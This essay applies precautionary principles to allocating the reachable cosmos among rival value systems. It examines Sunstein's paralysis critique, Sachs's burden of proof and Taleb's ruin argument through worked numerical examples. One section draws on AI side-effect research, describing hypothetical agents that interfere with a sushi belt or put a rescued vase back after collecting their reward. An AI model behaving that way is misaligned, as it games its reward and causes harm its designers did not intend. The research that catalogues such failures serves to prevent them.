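# Precaution Without a Neutral Baseline: Allocating the Long-Term Future

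## What is being decided, and what does precaution require?

Under the precautionary principle, a plausible threat of grave harm justifies precautions before anyone has proven the harm. The principle grew out of environmental policy. Germany adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the 1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified variations on the idea in at least fourteen international documents. Regulators have applied it to pesticides, medicines, genetically modified crops and the climate. In such cases a familiar state of affairs exists before the risky activity begins, and people who invoke the principle usually treat preserving that state as the safe course.

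The long-term future is a stranger case. People or their successors may one day settle much of the reachable universe, and whoever settles it, or writes the rules for settling it, may also decide which value systems get a share. A value system is a set of views about what is good, held by people or other agents who would use resources to promote it. Some value systems may be monstrous, so the choice seems to call for precaution. But nobody yet occupies these galaxies, and it is unclear which course would count as leaving things as they are. No known published source addresses this exact question, so applying precaution to the division of the cosmos is an inference from separate work on risk regulation and on space settlement.

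### How much there is to divide, and why a first division might last

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out how far anything leaving Earth today could ever get. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even light sent now will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which Ord puts at 16.5 billion light years. He estimates that there are about 20 billion galaxies within that limit (rounded up from 17.5 billion to reflect the uncertainty), containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord calls this region the affectable universe, and it is also known as the reachable universe.

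Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the travelling speed, so craft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 20 million galaxies. The estimate also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on it. He also sets aside the possibility that other civilisations reach part of the region first. Even so, the stake is large. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, claims that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

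Despite its size, the first division would not matter much if later generations could redo it. The main argument that they could not is in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the same series. MacAskill borrows a term from international relations, defence-dominance, for conditions in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If this is true of star systems, and remains true once technology has developed about as far as it can, then a weak owner can keep its stars against a strong rival, and the starting distribution could persist indefinitely. Owners might still sell stars or give them away, but what they had to trade would depend on what they got at the start.

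The allocation rule would then have very long-lasting effects. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power in the early years of settlement would keep it. An auction would favour whoever was rich at the time. *If the stars were given out today*, an essay on a personal website, offers a rough illustration: if people received stars in proportion to their present wealth, the 1.5 per cent of the population with more than a million dollars would get 47.5 per cent of them. A principled procedure would avoid some of this, though MacAskill adds that a misguided principle could also do lasting damage.

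The usual word for such permanence is lock-in, a state in which an allocation or a set of values can no longer be changed in practice. The definition includes "in practice" because, as MacAskill points out, rulers who could change course but never will shape the future just as firmly as rulers who cannot. The expansion of the universe may add a further barrier. Ord estimates that after roughly 150 billion years it will have cut every group of galaxies off from every other, which suggests that nobody outside a badly governed group could then intervene.

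There are good reasons to doubt that the first division will last. MacAskill concedes that castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways past both. Ord notes that a civilisation's values might drift over such spans until something quite different had replaced them, so a civilisation could keep its galaxies while its people abandoned its original values. The case for permanence depends on technology that does not yet exist, and no direct evidence supports it. Still, a decision maker does not need to be convinced that the first division will last, because a fair chance that it will is enough to make mistakes in it potentially irreversible.

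The decision may also come sooner than the distances suggest. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would provide enough energy to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could follow fairly soon after an AI-driven explosion of technological progress, though he is not confident it will happen within the lifetimes of people alive today.

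### Two errors and three options

A decision maker can go wrong by excluding a value system that was right. In the introduction to the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) holds that people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing now to a particular vision would be a great mistake. He also observes that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall radically short of what was possible. If so, this error could go unnoticed, because people living in a pleasant but mediocre future might have no way of telling how much better it would have been under the excluded value system.

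The opposite error is to admit a monstrous value system, meaning one whose adherents would use a galaxy in ways that make it worse than an empty one. The literature discusses this concern as "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought describes one way this could happen: the sort of person likely to become a global dictator is more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. Lock-in could preserve such a ruler's share.

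Words like "right" and "monstrous" need not assume objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that an antirealist, someone who denies such facts, can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences a person would have after an ideal process of reflection. Both errors remain possible on this reading, since people can be mistaken about what they would endorse on reflection.

The decision maker has three options: exclusion, which denies a value system any share of the cosmos; inclusion, which grants it a large or small share; and deferral, which leaves the cosmos unallocated until a later decision. MacAskill leans towards some deferral, and *How to Make the Future Better* raises the idea of delaying widespread space settlement to keep options open. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is warier about how to achieve it. Its *Space governance* argues that a largely ungoverned rush into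 space could make it far harder to agree on a period of reflection, but that serious delay sometimes takes more agreement between governments and companies than anyone can achieve. Deferral can therefore fail, because someone may start settling space while everyone else waits.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This demand is modest because it rules out only one reason for delay. Governments may still weigh costs or decline to act for other reasons.

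In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein writes that the strong form of the precautionary principle apparently first gained international recognition in the United Nations World Charter for Nature in 1982. The charter says activities should not proceed when their possible adverse effects "are not fully understood". A widely publicised version followed in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also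 requires an open and democratic process that includes potentially affected parties, and an examination of every alternative, "including no action".

Philosophers compare such rules by their harm condition, which is how bad a possible outcome must be for the rule to apply, and their knowledge condition, which is how well evidence must support that possibility. Rio and Wingspread have similar knowledge conditions, since neither requires full scientific proof. Their harm conditions differ. In the same Cato Institute article, Sunstein classes Wingspread as a strong version and notes that the strong version, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Wingspread also omits Rio's reference to cost-effectiveness and adds a provision on the burden of proof.

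Both texts concern health and the environment, so applying them to the cosmos means reading "harm" as a loss of value. On that reading, lock-in would make either of the two errors irreversible, so either would meet even Rio's narrower condition. Wingspread goes further and requires the proponent of "an activity" to make a case. How to apply that requirement to a choice between value systems is much less clear, because someone must first say which option is the activity.

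Critics argue that the weak form of the precautionary principle is vacuous and the strong form refutes itself. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to answer this dilemma in a book reviewed in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Sunstein similarly argues that the strong form is paralysing, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk.

### Baseline and default option

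In ordinary regulation, the status quo is both the baseline for measuring harm and benefit and the default option, which stands unless someone makes the case against it. People seldom notice that these are separate roles because the same state of affairs fills both. When toxicologists assess a new pesticide, for example, they compare the health of people exposed to it with the health of people living without it, so life without the pesticide is the baseline. It is also the default option, because the regulator keeps the pesticide off the market if the manufacturer fails to prove it safe.

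In climate policy, the baseline is different from the default option. Scientists commonly measure warming against pre-industrial temperatures, but if no government acts, emissions continue and temperatures move further from that baseline.

The Rio and Wingspread texts differ in how much they rely on a baseline and a default option. The word "degradation" in the Rio Declaration implies a better state to compare against, and so a baseline. Wingspread also implies a baseline, but its burden-of-proof rule needs a default option as well, and the phrase "no action" suggests that its drafters expected people to recognise one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes a similar distinction, listing decision rules among the action-guiding readings of the principle and the reversed burden of proof among the procedural ones.

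Loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one likes gains of the same size, helps explain why the baseline so often goes unexamined. Sunstein attributes much of the precautionary principle's appeal to it. He argues that people see a decline from the status quo as a loss and take precautions against it, but overlook benefits that never arrive because the status quo continued. If exclusion is treated as the status quo, people may therefore overlook the great good that an excluded value system would have done, whereas they would see the same outcome as a loss if inclusion were the status quo.

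### An example with numbers

Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, that there are 100 galaxies and two value systems, A and B. An empty galaxy is worth 0. In scenario 1, a galaxy is worth +1 under A and −3 under B, so A is right and B is monstrous. In scenario 2, a galaxy is worth 0 under A and +1 under B, so B is right and a galaxy under A is merely wasted. The decision maker does not know which scenario is true.

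| Option | Scenario 1 (A right, B monstrous) | Scenario 2 (B right, A worthless) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude B: A gets 100 galaxies | 100 | 0 |
| Include B: A and B get 50 each | −100 | 50 |
| Defer, and the wait holds: the right system gets 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Defer, and the wait fails: the wrong system seizes 99 | −297 | 0 |

Inclusion totals −100 in scenario 1 because A's 50 galaxies contribute 50 and B's contribute −150. Deferral loses one galaxy because cosmic expansion carries it out of reach during the wait, though in reality losing 1 per cent would take about 50 million years. The two rows for deferral show extreme cases. One assumes that waiting reveals the right answer and that everybody then abides by it. The other assumes that the wrong side wins the scramble, although the right side could win instead.

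The −3 is arbitrary, but counting bad outcomes more heavily than good ones has some support. MacAskill's personal estimate, from draft work on moral uncertainty, is that evils such as suffering deserve around four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. The question could also be about excluding A instead of B. Excluding A would yield −300 in scenario 1 and 100 in scenario 2.

Someone with trustworthy probabilities for the scenarios could choose between including and excluding B by comparing average outcomes. Including B is 200 worse than excluding it in scenario 1 and 50 better in scenario 2, so including B has the higher average only if scenario 2 is more than four times as likely as scenario 1. Precautionary principles are meant for people without such probabilities, who need to know what counts as harm.

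Here the baseline changes whether excluding B counts as a harm. Excluding B does no harm in either scenario compared with an empty cosmos, since its worst result is 0, but it loses 50 in scenario 2 compared with an equal split. The default option determines who has to make the case. If the default is exclusion, B's supporters must show that B is safe to admit. If it is inclusion, B's opponents must show that B is dangerous. If it is deferral, anyone who wants to allocate the galaxies now must justify doing so, whichever system they favour.

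## Why is precaution said to forbid every option, and how does a baseline stop that?

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle has no bias towards regulation. In his view it "leads in no direction at all", because it rules out regulating, leaving things alone and everything in between. Critics often complain that the principle is too expensive, since a government that paid to remove every conceivable danger would soon run out of money and leave its citizens poorer. Sunstein sees some truth in this complaint, but thinks it overlooks the fact that poverty is dangerous too. A principle that requires people to guard against danger should therefore also require them to guard against the poverty that precautions cause.

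Sunstein takes the precautionary principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To avoid attacking an absurd version of the principle, he adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. He then claims that in the cases regulators argue about, every option carries such a risk, including inaction. The principle therefore forbids every option, including the precaution its supporters wanted.

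Sunstein concludes that, as a matter of logic, no society can be highly precautionary about all risks. This is slightly too strong. If a government could remove a danger at no cost and without side effects, the precautionary principle would clearly require it to do so. The argument therefore depends on evidence that such cases are rare, which Sunstein supplies through examples.

### Arsenic in drinking water

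One of his examples is a dispute from the first year of George W. Bush's presidency. The American standard for arsenic in drinking water was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to lower it to 10. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous low levels of arsenic were, so estimates of the lives the stricter standard would save ranged from about five a year to as many as 112. It would cost more than $200 million a year.

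Both the old arsenic standard and a stricter one carry risks. There is a plausible risk that the old standard kills more than a hundred people a year, which is a precautionary reason for the government to tighten it. But Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that in parts of the West and Midwest the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close, and that residents then dug private wells with even worse water.

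The expense itself may also cause deaths. Some researchers believe that costly regulation damages health, for instance by making poor people poorer. One estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent, and another is one for every $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause roughly 28 or 13 deaths a year. If the principle forbids the old standard because of the deaths arsenic might cause, it also forbids the new one because of the deaths the expense and the wells might cause. A compromise standard of 25 parts per billion, for example, would carry some of each risk.

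Sunstein acknowledges that the link between spending and mortality is disputed. He only needs reasonable people to believe in it, because the strong principle requires no stronger evidence. This makes his argument effective against a principle with a very weak knowledge condition, but less effective against one that requires stronger evidence. A regulator who found the evidence on arsenic much stronger than the evidence on spending could act on the first and set the second aside. The example also does not show that tightening the standard was a mistake. If the true number of lives saved was close to 112, the stricter standard was probably worth having. Sunstein would reply that anyone who reasons this way is weighing a policy's health benefits against its harms, and no longer needs the strong precautionary principle.

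His other examples show different ways a precaution can backfire. Long testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market, but it also keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power would probably increase fossil fuel use. Ground-level ozone appears to cause a range of health problems, including some deaths, but there is also evidence that it reduces cataracts and skin cancer, so the principle seems to require both strict controls on ozone and none at all.

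Sunstein repeated the charge in *Laws of Fear* (2005), writing that the principle "bans the very steps that it requires". The legal scholar Noah Sachs quotes this line in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) before defending the principle against it.

### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that the principle forbids every option, and that many people still find it helpful because they apply it to some risks and fail to notice the rest. Governments are selective too. For example, European regulators have been stricter than American ones about hormones in beef, while American regulators have been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and in donated blood.

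Sunstein thinks psychology accounts for much of this selectiveness, with loss aversion playing a large role. In the classic experiments, people who were given a coffee mug, a chocolate bar or a pair of binoculars valued the item far more than people who were not. He argues that people treat the status quo the same way. Those who want to ban therapeutic cloning as a precaution, for instance, tend not to count the patients it might have cured.

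Loss aversion often goes together with a belief that nature is benign. People who believe this take the natural state of things as the baseline and see human interference with it as damage. Sunstein replies that nature is often dangerous and always changing. He cites a survey in which 85 per cent of toxicologists rejected the idea that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. He also cites an estimate that human sources account for only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths caused by ionising radiation in England each year.

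Vivid images make the selection worse. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When it was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so people gave little weight to how likely the shock was.

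Sunstein was writing about things like pesticides and power stations, so applying this point to value systems is an inference. But vividness would strengthen any tendency towards exclusion, because a galaxy full of torture chambers is much easier to picture than a good that perhaps nobody alive understands.

The psychological explanation may show why people adopt a baseline without thinking about it, but it does not show that every baseline is arbitrary. Sunstein himself grants that interfering with natural systems can cause unexpected trouble, which is some reason to be more suspicious of a change than of the state before it. A defender of precaution can therefore accept most of the psychology and still try to justify a particular baseline.

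### The same argument with galaxies

The earlier example with 100 galaxies shows what a baseline does. In scenario 1, value system A is right and B is monstrous. In scenario 2, B is right and A is worthless.

Neither of the two simple precautionary rules considered here is Sunstein's own. Rule 1 forbids any option with a plausible outcome of zero or less. It therefore forbids excluding B, which might yield 0, including B, which might yield −100, and deferring, which might yield −297 if the wait breaks down and B's supporters seize the galaxies. The decision maker must do one of these three things, so Rule 1 produces the paralysis Sunstein describes.

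Rule 2 names one of the three options as the baseline and forbids any option that ends 50 or more below it in at least one scenario. Here a scenario also includes whether a wait would hold or fail, so the original two scenarios become four cases. The table gives each option's largest shortfall across the four cases.

| Baseline | Exclude B | Include B | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude B | 0: permitted | 200: forbidden | 397: forbidden |
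| Include B | 50: forbidden | 0: permitted | 197: forbidden |
| Defer | 99: forbidden | 199: forbidden | 0: permitted |

In the first row, the baseline is exclusion, which yields 100 in scenario 1. Including B in that scenario yields −100, which is 200 worse than the baseline. Waiting would yield −297 if the wait failed, which is 397 worse. Rule 2 forbids both options, so only exclusion is left.

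If inclusion is the baseline, excluding B is reckless because it yields 0 in scenario 2, where inclusion would have yielded 50. Deferral also fails, because a failed wait in scenario 1 ends 197 below inclusion. If deferral is the baseline, the other options are compared with a wait that succeeds, which yields 99. Exclusion then falls 99 short in scenario 2, and inclusion falls 199 short in scenario 1. In each row, Rule 2 permits only the baseline.

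The baseline option always passes Rule 2. Let v(x, s) be the value of option x in scenario s, and let b be the baseline option. Rule 2 forbids x if v(b, s) − v(x, s) is 50 or more in any scenario. When x is the baseline, the difference is v(b, s) − v(b, s), which is zero in every scenario, however terrible the outcome. A rule of this form can therefore never forbid every option. But this result doesn't depend on the facts about A and B, and in this example the choice of baseline determines the answer.

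The threshold of 50 makes some difference. If Rule 2 forbade only shortfalls of 100 or more, excluding B would be permitted under all three baselines, because its largest shortfall is 99. The shortfall stays below 100 because excluding B loses fairly little in scenario 2. If a galaxy under B were worth +10 in that scenario instead of +1, including B would yield 500 and excluding it would still yield 0, so the only option permitted under each baseline would again be the baseline itself. A higher threshold makes the choice of baseline matter less when the stakes are modest, but the stakes in dividing the cosmos may be as large as stakes can be.

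A baseline must also be one of the available options to guarantee an escape from paralysis. Rule 1 in effect compares every option with a permanently empty cosmos, which is worth 0. Because that cosmos is not one of the three options, none of them is guaranteed to beat it in every scenario, and none does.

Sunstein's arsenic figures show the same pattern. Consider a rule against any change that could plausibly cause a net loss of 20 or more lives a year. If the standard is 50 parts per billion, the rule forbids tightening it, because that might save only five lives while the expense led to 28 deaths, a net loss of 23. If the standard is already 10, the rule forbids relaxing it, because that might cause 112 deaths. The rule therefore preserves whichever standard is in force when it is adopted.

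Philosophers have proposed other ways to avoid paralysis, such as Daniel Steel's requirement that a precautionary rule not forbid the precaution it recommends. But people who apply strong precaution usually rely on a baseline. In their defences of strong precaution, Sachs and the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb both give reasons for choosing one.

### Putting the burden on the proponent

Like the Wingspread statement, Sachs's version of the strong principle makes regulation the default, and the person who wants to carry on the activity must overcome that presumption. But he limits it to serious threats because he thinks it would be unworkable if trivial dangers could trigger it.

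His main evidence is that American law has used this approach for decades without paralysis. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, nobody may sell a new drug until its manufacturer has run clinical trials and persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Congress passed the act in 1938, after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had poisoned more than a hundred people, and strengthened it in 1962 to require the agency's active approval. The American pharmaceutical industry has still remained highly innovative. Similar rules cover pesticides, hazardous waste sites and large sources of air pollution.

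Sachs therefore calls the paralysis charge overstated. He says that the principle, properly implemented, leaves regulators free to consider trade-offs and alternatives. Legislators could even require a cost-benefit test, as long as the company had to show that the benefits of its product outweighed the costs. He also concedes that the principle is unsuitable as a rule for every danger, and much of Sunstein's criticism is aimed at such a rule.

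The burden of proof resolves the deadlock because it falls only on the side proposing an activity. Sunstein asks whether long testing or quick release is the precautionary course for a new drug. Under Sachs's rule it is long testing, because the manufacturer is the one proposing an activity. Patients may die while they wait, and legislators may consider those deaths when they design the system, but the deaths do not create a presumption in favour of selling the drug. Regulators therefore have a default, life without the new drug, which is usually also the baseline.

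The success of drug licensing shows that a burden-shifting rule can produce decisions. It is weaker evidence that the rule weighs the risks on both sides correctly, since Sunstein could say the rule works only because lawmakers decided in advance which risk should trigger it. Sachs comes close to accepting this. He writes that "some default decision rule must be chosen", and that the best rule may vary between areas of law. He also argues that laws putting the burden on the government are not neutral, because they assume that the existing mix of products deserves protection. Laws that put the burden on companies are surely not neutral either. This is not a serious problem for Sachs, because an elected legislature can choose the default and be held accountable for it.

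Several of these conditions are missing when the choice is between value systems, a case that Sachs does not discuss. In the example, A's supporters want 100 galaxies and B's supporters want 50. Both groups propose something that might be disastrous, so both are proponents and carry the burden of proof. Neither is likely to meet it. A drug company can run a trial, but nobody has agreed on what would count as a successful trial of a value system, and agreement would be especially hard to reach if MacAskill is right that people have almost no idea what the best futures look like.

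If neither group can prove its case, Sachs's rule puts both proposals on hold. But somebody has to enforce the hold. The FDA's prohibition works because people who knowingly sell unapproved drugs can go to prison. Without such an authority, a hold may restrain only the people willing to obey it, and the wrong side may seize 99 galaxies in the meantime. The −297 in the table is the result of an unenforceable hold.

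Sachs notes that strong precaution also needs a "decider" to judge whether the proponent has met the burden of proof. The FDA can do this for medicines partly because it doesn't sell them. But anyone deciding whether B is safe to admit would have their own views about what is good, and a decider who sided with A would be like a drug company ruling on a competitor's application.

Some of Sachs's case still applies to allocating the long-term future. He argues that checks in advance make most sense when later remedies are likely to fail, and lock-in would be an extreme example. He also values the burden of proof because it makes companies investigate their own products. He reports that under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which places the burden on the EPA, basic toxicity data exist for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals introduced in the United States. Groups that could claim galaxies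 without having to justify themselves would have just as little incentive to examine their own values. Asking every group to make a case could be worthwhile even if it did not settle who should win when every case fell short.

### Confining precaution to ruin

A second way to avoid paralysis is to apply the principle less often. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve it for threats of ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. This includes harm from small-scale nuclear power, since even a bad accident would damage a limited area. They treat genetically modified crops as a threat of ruin because the plants can spread and breed with wild relatives all over the world.

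They give two mathematical reasons for treating ruin differently. The first is that a risk of ruin that looks reasonable once makes ruin almost certain if it is taken enough times. If each of a series of independent gambles carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a risk of one in ten thousand each time, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent after ten thousand gambles and more than 99 per cent after fifty thousand.

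The second reason is that Taleb and colleagues treat the harm of ruin as infinite. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Multiplying infinite harm by even a tiny probability still gives infinity. They take the possible gains from any gamble to be finite, so no gain can compensate for a real chance of ruin.

This directly answers the paralysis charge. People who cross the road risk their own lives, but one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die, so the principle does not forbid crossing. Most innovation is similar, since a local failure leaves the rest of the system intact and people can learn from it. Taleb and colleagues reason similarly about golden rice, a genetically modified crop that Sunstein uses as an example. He points out that banning it might cause deaths in poor countries. They reply that malnutrition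 has other remedies, including ordinary vitamin supplements in food, and that the benefits of the rice cannot justify a risk to the whole food system.

A narrower principle could still forbid everything if every option carried some chance of ruin. Expected harm could not rank the options either, because an option with one chance in a billion of ruin would have the same infinite expected harm as an option with one chance in two. Taleb and colleagues therefore need at least one option with practically no chance of ruin, and they find it in nature. They say that the Earth has been through trillions of natural variations a day for more than three billion years, and life has survived. They rely on this "track record", meaning the statistical weight of a very large number of trials, and deny, in answer to Sunstein, that their argument requires believing nature is kind. For the same reason, they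 generally prefer holding back or removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention against it.

This is a better defence of a baseline than Rule 2 could offer. Rule 2 lets the baseline pass because it cannot be worse than itself, whereas Taleb and colleagues present evidence that the baseline is safe. The evidence has two weaknesses. They acknowledge that mass extinctions have occurred at intervals of millions of years. Also, anyone able to inspect the record must live on a planet where life survived, so the record would show survival even if most such planets had been sterilised. The evidence still gives a reason to trust the old state of affairs more than an untested new one.

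No comparable record exists for a settled cosmos. As far as anyone knows, the galaxies within reach have been empty of civilisation for billions of years, which suggests that empty galaxies are no threat to life on Earth. But we can't infer from this whether leaving them empty would waste most of the good that the future could contain, or who might take them during a delay. Rival value systems have lived side by side in human history, but only for a few thousand years on one planet, where borders kept moving and no victory was permanent. Taleb and colleagues want a very long history before the absence of disaster counts for much, and human history is far too short to meet that standard.

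The mathematical arguments also fit this case poorly. The argument from repeated gambles does not apply to the first division, because lock-in would mean that it happens only once. The argument from infinite harm depends on gains being finite, but if a bad allocation could last as long as there is anyone to suffer from it, a good one could last just as long, and its benefits, added up in the same way, would also be infinite. Excluding the right value system could then count as ruin just as much as admitting a monstrous one, and all three options would carry a chance of ruin.

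Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading resources equally over many separate risks, so that no single mistake destroys everything, and putting barriers between parts of a system, so that damage cannot spread. This advice seems to fit the case. Dividing the galaxies between value systems would spread the risk, and if MacAskill is right that star systems would be easy to defend, distance might act as a barrier. But spreading bets works less well when a bad bet can lose more than was staked on it. If B's 50 galaxies were merely worthless in scenario 1, an equal split would still leave A's 50 points of value, but B is monstrous there, so its galaxies have negative value and the split totals −100.

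## What could “doing nothing” mean while the cosmos is unallocated?

Sachs uses life without the new drug as the baseline, and Taleb and colleagues use nature without the new crop. In both cases, the baseline is what happens if nobody does anything new. Doing nothing is harder to define for galaxies that nobody has settled yet.

Some of the most exact definitions of "doing nothing" come from computer science. Researchers want artificial agents to complete tasks without damaging their surroundings, so the researchers have to specify what those surroundings would have been like without the agent. The definitions also fit other decision makers, such as governments or companies. No known source applies them to the division of the cosmos, so the applications to galaxies below are inferences.

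### Three definitions of inaction

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the actual state of the world at each moment with a baseline state. The agent's reward is its task reward minus a penalty, β × d, where d is the distance between the two states and β is the weight on that distance. The starting state is s₀, and the actual state at time t is sₜ. A bracketed superscript gives the time from which the agent is idle, so sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the state the world would have reached at time t if the agent had been idle from the start.

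The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀. It works well when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise it causes a fault called interference, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. An agent has to cross the room while the belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the dish would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt, even though it could have crossed the room just as quickly without touching the dish.

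Another baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, sₜ⁽⁰⁾. Other people's actions continue in that world, so the customer eats the sushi there too and the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the never-acted world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that some offsetting is welcome, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Undoing old changes is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them.

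The baseline can also be the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, which Naiff and Goel call future inaction. At time t, the baseline state k steps ahead is sₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾. Krakovna and colleagues use a stepwise version, which replaces only the agent's latest action with inaction, comparing sₜ with sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. This penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

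The stepwise version can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the new baseline. Researchers remedy this with an "inaction rollout", in which they run the worlds with and without the agent's action forward, keep the agent idle in both, and compare them. The vase breaks only in the world where the agent put it on the belt. Naiff and Goel add that stopping can itself cause harm, for example when a self-driving car is about to enter a bend.

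### The definitions applied to galaxies

In the example with 100 galaxies, a galaxy under A is worth +1 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2, and a galaxy under B is worth −3 in scenario 1 and +1 in scenario 2. Suppose a state whose government supports A invents a fast engine and sells it to B's supporters. By year 20, the state has claimed 10 galaxies and B's supporters have claimed 30. If the state stops now, B's supporters will claim the other 60 by year 30. If the state had never acted, B's supporters would have had slower engines and claimed only 40 by then. The table gives the position in year 30 under each meaning of doing nothing, and under the state's proposal to split the galaxies equally.

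| Baseline or proposal | A's galaxies | B's galaxies | Empty | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The state never acted | 0 | 40 | 60 | −120 | 40 |
| The state stops now | 10 | 90 | 0 | −260 | 90 |
| Proposal: equal split | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100 | 50 |

Compared with the starting state, the equal split is a serious harm in scenario 1. Compared with the world in which the state never acted, it is 20 better in scenario 1 and 10 better in scenario 2. Compared with stopping now, it is 160 better in scenario 1 and 40 worse in scenario 2. A rule against ending 50 or more below the baseline would therefore forbid the split under the first baseline but allow it under the other two.

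The faults in the sushi bar and vase examples have counterparts here. To keep the cosmos as it was at the start, the state would have to stop everyone else from settling it, by force if necessary, and few people would call that doing nothing. Even a perfect enforcer would eventually fail, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

With the never-acted baseline, the state would have a reason to cut B's supporters back from 90 galaxies to 40, because the engine sale let them claim the other 50. This might be reasonable a year after the sale, but much less so after generations had lived there. A precautionary rule counts only changes for the worse, so it would not reward the state for undoing something good, whereas the vase penalty does. But B's extra galaxies are a harm in scenario 1 and a benefit in scenario 2, and the state does not know which scenario is true.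 No one could check the figure of 40 either, because it describes a history that never happened. The figure might also depend on whether "never acted" means that the state existed and stayed idle or that it never existed.

Stopping now avoids these problems by accepting everything that has already happened. The state keeps its 10 galaxies and B's supporters keep their 30, however they got them. If a group seized one galaxy a year, each seizure would become part of the next year's baseline.

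Delayed effects are also much harder to handle on this scale. Krakovna and colleagues weight the state k steps into a rollout by γᵏ, where γ is below 1, so later effects count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step is a year, an effect 1,000 years away has less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. Even at the speed of light, a spacecraft would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so whatever it did there would have almost no weight in the rollout. Setting γ very close to 1 would fix the weighting, but somebody would then have to forecast millions of years of history.

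### Whose inaction?

An inaction baseline depends on who counts as the agent, because everyone else keeps acting. Suppose A's supporters and B's supporters could each claim all 100 galaxies if the other group stood aside. If A's supporters do nothing, B's supporters take everything, which is worth −300 in scenario 1 and 100 in scenario 2. If B's supporters do nothing, A's supporters take everything, which is worth 100 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2. The cosmos stays empty only if both groups do nothing.

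A company considering a launch therefore can't assume that holding back will leave the galaxies as they are. If its competitors would claim the same ones, its restraint mainly affects who gets them. Humanity as a whole has no known competitors, so its inaction would leave the cosmos empty.

But humanity is not an agent in the way a company is, because it has no board or government that could decide for everyone to stay at home. To keep the cosmos empty, all the states and companies able to leave would have to agree not to, and someone would have to stop any that broke the agreement. That enforcement would have to continue for as long as anybody could build a spacecraft. A treaty organisation that did nothing would leave its members free to settle space. In theory, the cosmos would stay empty if humanity as a whole did nothing, but in practice keeping it empty would probably take constant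 work by somebody.

### Is an empty cosmos neutral?

Some moral views would treat an empty cosmos as a disaster, even though the example makes emptiness look like a natural baseline by giving an empty galaxy a value of 0. If MacAskill is right that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and if more resources allow proportionally more good, a permanently empty cosmos would lose nearly all the value the future could have had. People mainly concerned about s-risks could instead see it as a relief, because it would avoid suffering on an enormous scale.

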